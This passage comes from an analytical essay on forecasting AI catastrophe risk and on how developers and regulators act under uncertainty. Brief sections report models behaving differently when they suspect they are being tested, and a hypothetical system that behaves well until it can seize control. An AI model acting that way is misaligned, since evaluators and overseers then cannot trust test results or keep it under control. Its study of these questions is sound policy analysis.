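| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
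|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (median) | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| AIRO (median of four models) | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A "catastrophic outcome", or extinction | None, or a few decades | 10–25%, or 25% |
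| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | About 50% |

Amodei's row has two versions because Scribner reports his estimate as the chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports it as the chance of human extinction.

The panel's forecasts depend greatly on which outcome the question describes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, but only a 2% chance of the catastrophe in the table by the same date. The forecasts also depend on how fast AI advances. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

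Differences like these can create apparent contradictions. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, reported a mean probability of more than 10% for "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 from most of the risks it covered, while the panel's median was 0.3%. However, the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and a few very high answers can raise a mean without changing the median much.

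The gap between Hubinger and the panel has a different cause. If AI killed everyone within a decade, it would also have killed more than 10% of people by 2050, so Hubinger's event can't be more likely than the panel's. To be consistent, an expert who gives the panel's event a 2% chance must give Hubinger's event 2% or less, but Hubinger gives it more than 10%. Adjusting for the difference in questions therefore widens the gap. The gap remains even if AI advances rapidly, because the median expert still gives the panel's event only 5% in that case. Irving's estimate is harder to compare because it has no deadline, but he expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome. The panel's nearest figure is 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid.

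Panel members also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all its questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

None of these figures is an estimate of *p*, because they cover every AI system up to some date rather than a single release. They also depend on the precautions forecasters expect people to take. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. A government that used their low estimates as a reason not to make such rules would remove one of the reasons the estimates were low.

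### How AIRO works, and how accurate it might be

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects forecasts from four of the most capable AI models, which at its launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The published figure is the median of the four. For a catastrophe by 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). They are not independent, because all four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and can read the same web pages. AIRO runs every week, so the forecasts change. Harford gives the published figure for 2050 as under 5%.

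Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe yet, so the case for trusting them rests on how well forecasters have done on questions that have since been resolved. ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI forecasters. Some of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and the others come from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

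Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten the prices they were given. But those 527 include the superforecasters, so the result is no reason to prefer them to the best AI systems.

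Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November, AI forecasters equalled or beat the top humans on both ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. These were mostly specialised systems, and Alexander put general-purpose models of the kind AIRO uses about six months behind them. He also describes two weaknesses that matter more for AIRO. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. The panel's median expert had earlier given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

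Forecasters' record on AI progress is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts with results on several benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. But if forecasters do tend to underestimate progress, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe are probably too low by their own reasoning, because they think catastrophe is about five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow.

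### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The institute had already tested whether discussion would bring forecasters closer together. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. They exchanged arguments and could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting one another's forecasts.

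The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of AI experts' forecasts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters gave 1% or less.

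Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as good Bayesians. It is less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions where no result would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as evidence about AI.

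The forecasts also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is unusually concerned about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader noted in a comment on the announcement that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

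The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than any of this. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, their estimates were about a million times lower in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to such questions, but the tournament did not test this. If even a small part of the effect carried over to them, it could be larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

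The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the 172 questions that could be scored by 2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and experts gave 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%.

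These results support the experts' view of how fast AI would advance, but they are weak evidence about whether advanced AI will be lethal. Participants' accuracy on the scored questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. This is unsurprising, because the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, and the outcome of a shared prediction cannot show which group is right about long-term risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, but they will help settle the disagreement only where the two groups made different predictions.

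### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. There are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI, and comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution don't tell us whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur and how much harm they would do. No such theory exists for technology and politics.

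The remaining way to defend these forecasts is to point to the forecasters' good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI catastrophe, and that it is hard to tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would score better.

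That calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,100 if every question had a true probability below 1%. Researchers could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration with a test made up of questions about rare events. The test would have to be much larger to detect it in a forecaster who never gave a probability below 1 in 10,000, and it still wouldn't show that skill at predicting other rare events carries over to AI.

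Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages them to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately set aside reasons for underestimation because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof. That rule may be fair in political argument, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low, and forecasters' record on AI progress suggests they are too low.

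Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone relies on estimates of likelihood, and that numbers at least make them clear. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Those are also judgements about an unprecedented future. Avoiding numbers therefore doesn't avoid guesswork, but that doesn't mean anyone's guesses are good enough to justify a burdensome restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasting technical milestones and economic effects, where forecasts can be checked against outcomes to learn who is reliable.

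Harford notes that people make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build reputations as well as to guide decisions, and he doubts that exchanging figures for P(doom) is a good way to begin a serious discussion of regulation. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast total demand for computing power but did not consider whether mainframes or laptops would supply it. Even with a perfect forecast of total demand, they would not have known what to build. Similarly, a developer who knew only that the chance of catastrophe was 5% would not know which safeguards to strengthen.

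Some people who give high estimates also warn against taking them literally. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has put the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such estimates is making a wild guess. Irving says he is not claiming precision, and that his 50% reflects how many basic debates about AI remain unresolved. But 20% or 70% would reflect that equally well, and the choice between them could matter a great deal to someone weighing the drawbacks of the pause in AI development that he recommends.

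Harford sees more promise in AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can observe whether these happen. AIRO covers several levels of harm, including one set at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If enough smaller incidents occurred, analysts could try to extrapolate to larger ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. This would work if the worst AI disasters were larger versions of the small ones, but it would fail if the main danger were a system that behaved well until it could seize control, since such a system might not cause smaller incidents first.

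### Turning several estimates into one

An analyst advising the developer still has to report the disagreement somehow. Suppose five forecasters estimate *p* for the release decision at 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 5% and 20%. (These figures are invented.) The analyst could combine them in three common ways:

- The *median* is the middle estimate.
- The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the estimates divided by five.
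- The *geometric mean of odds* is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, converted back into a probability.

| Method | Pooled *p* | Release now | Release with safeguards | Delay | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.20% | 7.98 | 7.58 | 0 | Release now |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.66% | 3.31 | 6.62 | 0 | Release with safeguards |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.07% | −41.21 | −2.55 | 0 | Delay |

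The same five opinions can support any of the three options, so an analyst who reported only one of these numbers would in effect be making the decision.

The median does not depend on how high the highest estimates are. If the two most worried forecasters had said 50% and 90%, the median would still be 0.2%. The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the highest estimate, which here contributes 4 of the 5.07 percentage points. If that forecaster had said 10% instead of 20%, the mean would be 3.07% and the developer would release with safeguards. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low estimates. If the most optimistic forecaster had said one in a million, the geometric mean would fall to 0.19% and the developer would release now, although the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were.

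If the five estimates are equally credible, the arithmetic mean is the right one to act on, as with Carlsmith's steps, but the other two methods also have advantages. With the geometric mean, evidence that triples every forecaster's odds of catastrophe also triples the pooled odds. This isn't true of the arithmetic mean. Tripling the odds of 5.07% gives 13.8%, but averaging the five updated estimates gives 11.5%. They differ because forecasters who thought a catastrophe more likely were also less surprised by the evidence, so they should now have more weight. The median has the best practical record of the three, since the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But that record comes from ordinary questions, where a very high estimate was usually wrong.

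The choice of method matters less when forecasters roughly agree. AIRO's median for 2050 is 6%, and the arithmetic mean of its four forecasts is about 5.25%.

### Distributions, ranges and separate models

The analyst could show the whole distribution instead. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the survey-based analysis of Carlsmith's steps described earlier, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers a chart of the possible values. A chart of the five invented estimates would show that they form two clusters, but not whether the spread came from confident people who disagreed or from people who were each very unsure. Murphy and colleagues found that both kinds of variation matter. The developer would still need a mean, or some other rule, to make a decision.

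An analyst who reports a range makes fewer claims but omits the clusters. The five estimates run from 0.05% to 20%, and leaving out the highest and lowest gives 0.1% to 5%, the developer's original range. The wider range changes neither the maxmin choice nor the options that maximality permits. The ends of a range also depend on whom the analyst asks. Including Yampolskiy would raise the upper end of any survey to 99.99%, and adding respondents can widen the range but not narrow it unless the analyst discards some answers. Published estimates therefore show which probabilities informed people hold, but not which ones the evidence excludes. The evidence currently determines neither a single probability nor the ends of a range.

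The last format keeps the rival views separate and explains what divides them. None of the five forecasters puts *p* between 0.25% and 3.85%, where safeguards are the best option. On their own estimates, three would release now and two would delay, so using the geometric mean leads to safeguards, which none of them would choose. Suppose the three optimists think that a system's behaviour in tests is a good guide to its behaviour after release, and the other two think it is not. The average estimate is about 0.12% in the first group and 12.5% in the second. The developer should release now if it gives the second view less than about 1% of the weight, delay if it gives it more than about 30%, and use safeguards in between. It still has to choose a weight, but it can investigate how well tests predict behaviour after release.

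The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress already work in this way. The median forecasts were 1% under slow progress, 5% under rapid progress and 2% overall. If one person held all three views and considered only those two scenarios, they would be giving rapid progress a 25% chance. A reader who thinks forecasters have underestimated AI could raise that chance to 80% and keep the other two forecasts, which gives 4.2% overall. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* uses a similar format. Its median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. People can observe whether AI has reached such a level, so they can tell which figure applies.

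Separate models can make weak evidence look well organised. The panel's 5% for rapid progress is as untested as its overall 2%, and giving a forecast for each of two models leaves out the possibility that both are wrong. Conditional probabilities can also mislead people about cause and effect. In Alexander's example of an election, a bad economy might help the opposition win and then continue, so a forecast that the economy will be bad if the opposition wins does not mean that voting for the opposition would do harm. Similarly, catastrophe might be less likely in worlds where developers delay their releases, but only because those developers are more careful in other ways.

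A developer or regulator mainly needs to know how much an action would change the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates the effect of such a change in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), although he says he is too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the danger. If research lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save more than eight million lives in expectation, whether the probability began at 1% or at 30%. But someone would still have to estimate the 0.1 points. AIRO has begun to produce forecasts for different policies, which is closer to what decision-makers need, but these forecasts rely on conditional questions, which AI forecasters have so far handled less well than ordinary ones.

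## How developers and regulators decide when a danger cannot be ruled out

AI developers have already had to act without an agreed probability of harm. Most of them rely on *capability thresholds*, which are written descriptions of the abilities that require a company to add protections to a system. With a threshold, a company can test whether its system has a certain ability instead of estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Testing for an ability is easier, but the results are often unclear, so the company also needs a rule for what to do in those cases.

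### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. When it released Claude Opus 4 that month, Anthropic explained that it had to apply stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The relevant threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

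In the system card for the model, Anthropic distinguishes *rule-out* tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from *rule-in* tests, which can show that it has crossed one. In the main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% with the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Claude Opus 4. *Uplift* is the ratio of a model group's score to the control group's. The long virology tasks in the table tested whether the models could do parts of the work themselves.

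| Test | Acceptable or ruled out | High risk or ruled in | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 2.8 or less | 5 or more | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | below 50% | above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | below 50% | above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. The trial's small size supports that caution. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points for both the control and Opus 4 averages. If those margins are standard deviations among about nine people per group, the 95% range for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, which includes the limit of 2.8.

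The trial could hardly have produced a rule-in result, however, because the control group averaged 25% and a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would require 105% if it means the difference between the two scores. Interpreting the virology results also required judgement. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out line on both tasks, but Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold, partly because of its lower uplift and because Deloitte's experts found its improvements too small to increase harm. The experts found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but both models still made critical errors, and every participant in the planning trial made at least one.

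Anthropic also said it was unsure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI asked how the company had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measure the danger at all.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company added classifiers, which are separate AI models that block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. The company also offered rewards to people who reported ways round the classifiers and introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests and add what Anthropic calls "moderate" computing costs, and vetted organisations can apply for exemptions. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further study showed they were unnecessary. Starting early also gave it practice in running them before they were needed.

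Among the rules for ranges of probabilities, this policy most resembles Bewley's, with protection as the status quo. In the release decision, a developer whose default is to use safeguards would drop them and release immediately only if every *p* in its range were below 0.25%, which is roughly what "far enough below" a threshold requires. Bewley's rule can preserve a dangerous default, but here the default is the protected option. A maxmin developer would also have compared safeguards with delay and, with an upper end of 5%, would have held back the model that Anthropic released. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described the reasoning in terms of whether the company could rule out the risk.

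The decision is weak evidence that Anthropic dislikes ambiguity, since a precise Bayesian who thought *p* was 1% would also have used safeguards.

### ChatGPT agent and "definitive evidence"

In July 2025, OpenAI faced a similar choice over ChatGPT agent, a system that can gather data, make spreadsheets and book travel with little supervision. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology was that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" of this ability but would treat the launch as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent was the first OpenAI product classified this way. Under OpenAI's framework, the classification meant that biological or chemical attacks by non-state groups could become more likely and frequent.

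On OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities, the agent had performed much like earlier models such as o3, which the company had not classified as High. OpenAI responded by training the agent to refuse requests that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, running classifiers all the time, and acting against users who broke the rules. These measures presumably burden biologists whose legitimate questions look dangerous, as well as OpenAI, which has to run the monitors.

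Anthropic said that it could not rule out the ability, meaning that the upper end of its probability range was too high to dismiss, while OpenAI said that it lacked definitive evidence, meaning that the lower end of its range was not high enough to establish the danger. A company could make either statement whether it put the chance of having crossed its threshold at 5% or at 60%, so readers learn very little from either about how much danger the safeguards were meant to prevent.

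*Risky Business*, from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and presented its approach as a model for other developers. OpenAI repeated the sentence almost word for word in the system card for its next major model, GPT-5. Repeating a precaution is reasonable if the next system is at least as capable. But the repeated sentence did not show whether the evidence of danger had become stronger, and outsiders could not judge whether the precaution was still provisional unless OpenAI said what result would end it.

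### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 concerned the speed of AI research. If AI systems speed up the work of building their successors, a company may have less time to notice and correct problems. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, so that a year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double that pace, because researchers may still have to wait for computers to finish training a model. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. For the threshold to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" all of this.

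In August, Anthropic publicly reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied the private report and further internal data. The table shows how uncertain the factor was.

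| Estimate of the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from figures in the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, as of October | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Judgement of most of METR's team, as of October | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the November 10 statement was about where the company's research is heading, not about a single model.

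Anthropic had been quicker to act on a near miss in 2025. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was about 90% of the 2.8 limit, and Anthropic considered that too close. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.97 as below the threshold, although it was 98.5% of a doubling. The two cases are not fully comparable, because 2.8 marked the limit of acceptable risk rather than the threshold itself, and the policy had changed in between. Still, an estimate of 1.97 would not have been enough if a company had to show it was far enough below a doubling.

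Acting on an expectation resembles using a single best forecast, as a precise Bayesian would. It suits a danger that shows up late in the data. Benchmark scores appear after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. However, outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what it is based on. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

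At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical activity in AI development and use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended. These plans require money and staff time, but Anthropic has not committed to slowing down. It says it cannot commit "unilaterally" to following its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as saying it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its research.

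If those rivals are dangerous enough, delay is no longer the safe option, as in the earlier example with a competitor. But a company that profits from continuing has an incentive to overestimate that danger and underestimate *p*.

### What "low risk" leaves out

Developers usually summarise their conclusions in words rather than probabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold, which is the condition for stronger precautions. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

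The word "low" can also cover larger differences. In the release decision, someone might reasonably call a probability of 0.2%, 2% or 4% low, but the best option is to release now at 0.2%, use safeguards at 2% and delay at 4%.

Anthropic's explanations of its risk ratings have not always made the ratings more precise. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining a "very low but not negligible" risk by saying that its models do not pose a "significant" risk of autonomous actions that contribute "significantly" to later catastrophes. Without a number, "significant" is as imprecise as "very low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic thought the probability had doubled,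 thought it had risen tenfold, or had only become less sure of its earlier estimate.

A developer can also rate a risk more confidently than its argument justifies. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR could object to the rating's confidence without believing that the risk was high or offering its own estimate.

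A developer may prefer words to numbers because an exact figure would suggest knowledge it does not have, but it could avoid that by stating a range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates likelihood on one scale, where "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%, and confidence on another, which reflects how good the evidence is. AI developers could do the same, though their ranges would often be so wide that readers might find them unhelpful. Even a wide range would show a regulator whether a rating of "low" excluded the probabilities at which the decision would change.

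### When a model suspects a test

All these ratings depend partly on tests, and developers learn less from a test if the model behaves differently when tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that a model often considered the possibility that it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

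Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its system is unsafe. For simplicity, it assumes that an unsafe system would certainly cause a catastrophe after release and a safe one never would. Safe systems pass a test 95% of the time. If unsafe systems pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of catastrophe from 5% to about 0.55%, and the developer should release with safeguards. If unsafe systems recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 4.7%, and the developer should delay. A developer that does not know which kind of test it has run can only put the probability between 0.55% and 4.7%, even though it began with a precise 5%.

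Test awareness can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

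A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by always making its estimates more pessimistic. The results also concern how agents respond to safety-relevant situations, not whether a model has a dangerous ability, so they do not show that Anthropic's or OpenAI's biology tests were wrong in either direction. It is better to measure the gap between tests and real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. A company can measure this gap for common decisions that it can observe after release, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

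### The evidence dilemma and the European code

Governments face the same problem with less access to the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the *evidence dilemma*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

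Bayesians and their critics can both accept this description, but it leaves open how much evidence a government needs, which depends on the measure. Requiring companies to report serious incidents imposes a fairly light burden and produces evidence, so a government could justify it under most of the rules for ambiguity. A ban on training larger models would sacrifice far more and stop some of the research that might show whether the ban was necessary.

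The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each serious risk they identify, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a score or a matrix, or in words. They must also decide in advance which levels of risk are acceptable, and add a *safety margin* for what they do not know about the model's abilities, the accuracy of their assessments and the effectiveness of their protections.

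The margin can decide a close case. If Anthropic had applied a 10% margin to its uplift line of 2.8, the line would have fallen to 2.52, just below Opus 4's 2.53. The same margin would have lowered the acceleration line from 2 to 1.8, which METR's figure of 1.97 exceeded in August. But the code sets no percentage, so a developer has to choose the margin itself, much as it has to choose the end of a credal set or the penalty in a multiplier rule, and it has a commercial reason to choose a small one. The code requires it to explain the choice to the EU's AI Office, so that someone without the same interest can object.

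Because companies may give their estimates in words, two of them could comply while using "moderate" to mean very different probabilities. Regulators could compare companies better if each one estimated the losses from the same scenario, as insurers do for terrorism.

### Adopting slowly while learning

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue formally for caution in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, firms in many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. If the new technology causes a disaster, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back to the old one. Society does not know whether the new technology is dangerous, but the longer no disaster occurs, the less likely it is to be dangerous.

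If μ is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes its disaster at an average rate of λ per year, then after *t* years without one the probability is

μ*e*^(−λ*t*) / (1 − μ + μ*e*^(−λ*t*)).

Suppose the developer's *p* starts at 5%. Releasing with safeguards becomes better than delay once *p* falls below 3.85%. If a dangerous technology would cause a disaster about once in ten years, that takes about 2.7 years without a disaster, or about 13.7 years if the average wait is fifty years.

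Acemoglu and Lensman show that adoption should start slowly and speed up as fear of a disaster fades. Sectors where the damage would be small relative to the gains should adopt first. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, because it makes the future more important relative to immediate gains and so increases the weight of irreversible damage. Private firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the harm they cause. A uniform tax on the technology helps but generally does not fully correct this, because the danger differs between sectors.

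The planner in the model is cautious because the damage would be irreversible and it may learn more later, not because it is averse to ambiguity. It has a precise initial probability and maximises expected value. The model is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only someone with an extreme dislike of uncertainty would slow down. But applying it requires the numbers that people disagree about. A regulator that did not know whether λ was one in ten years or one in fifty would not know whether to wait three years or fourteen.

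The basic model also assumes that people learn as time passes, whether or not they use the technology widely. This may be true of research on whether AI systems share a particular flaw, but where people learn mainly from use, slower adoption means slower learning. Years without a disaster are reassuring only if the technology stays much the same, and each new generation of AI models may bring new dangers. The model also has one planner controlling all adoption, so it leaves out foreign competitors who would keep adopting the technology. A small country that slowed down alone would lose the gains and might remain exposed to most of the danger.

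### What precaution costs

Critics of precaution can make a good case from the decisions on biology. Anthropic's main trial tested written plans rather than real attempts, and OpenAI admitted that its evidence was not definitive. Tests can rarely rule out an ability completely, so if companies may treat any danger they cannot rule out as a reason for restrictions, little will limit how far those restrictions go.

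Restrictions also burden people outside the companies. A vaccine researcher whose questions resemble a weapon-maker's may lose time or give up, and small laboratories may find it harder than large ones to get an exemption. These losses are easy to miss because nobody reports the experiment a blocked answer prevented. In the release decision, if blocked research increased the losses caused by safeguards from 2 units to 6, safeguards would be better than immediate release only if *p* were above about 0.74%, rather than 0.25%.

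This argument is much stronger against bans and long delays than against narrow safeguards that a company can remove, for roughly the reason Sunstein gives in his test for maximin. Anthropic's classifiers blocked a small class of content and left the rest of the model available. A company does not need strong evidence of danger to justify such a safeguard if it measures how many legitimate requests are blocked and loosens or removes the safeguard when there are too many. A government that limits what everyone may build needs better evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

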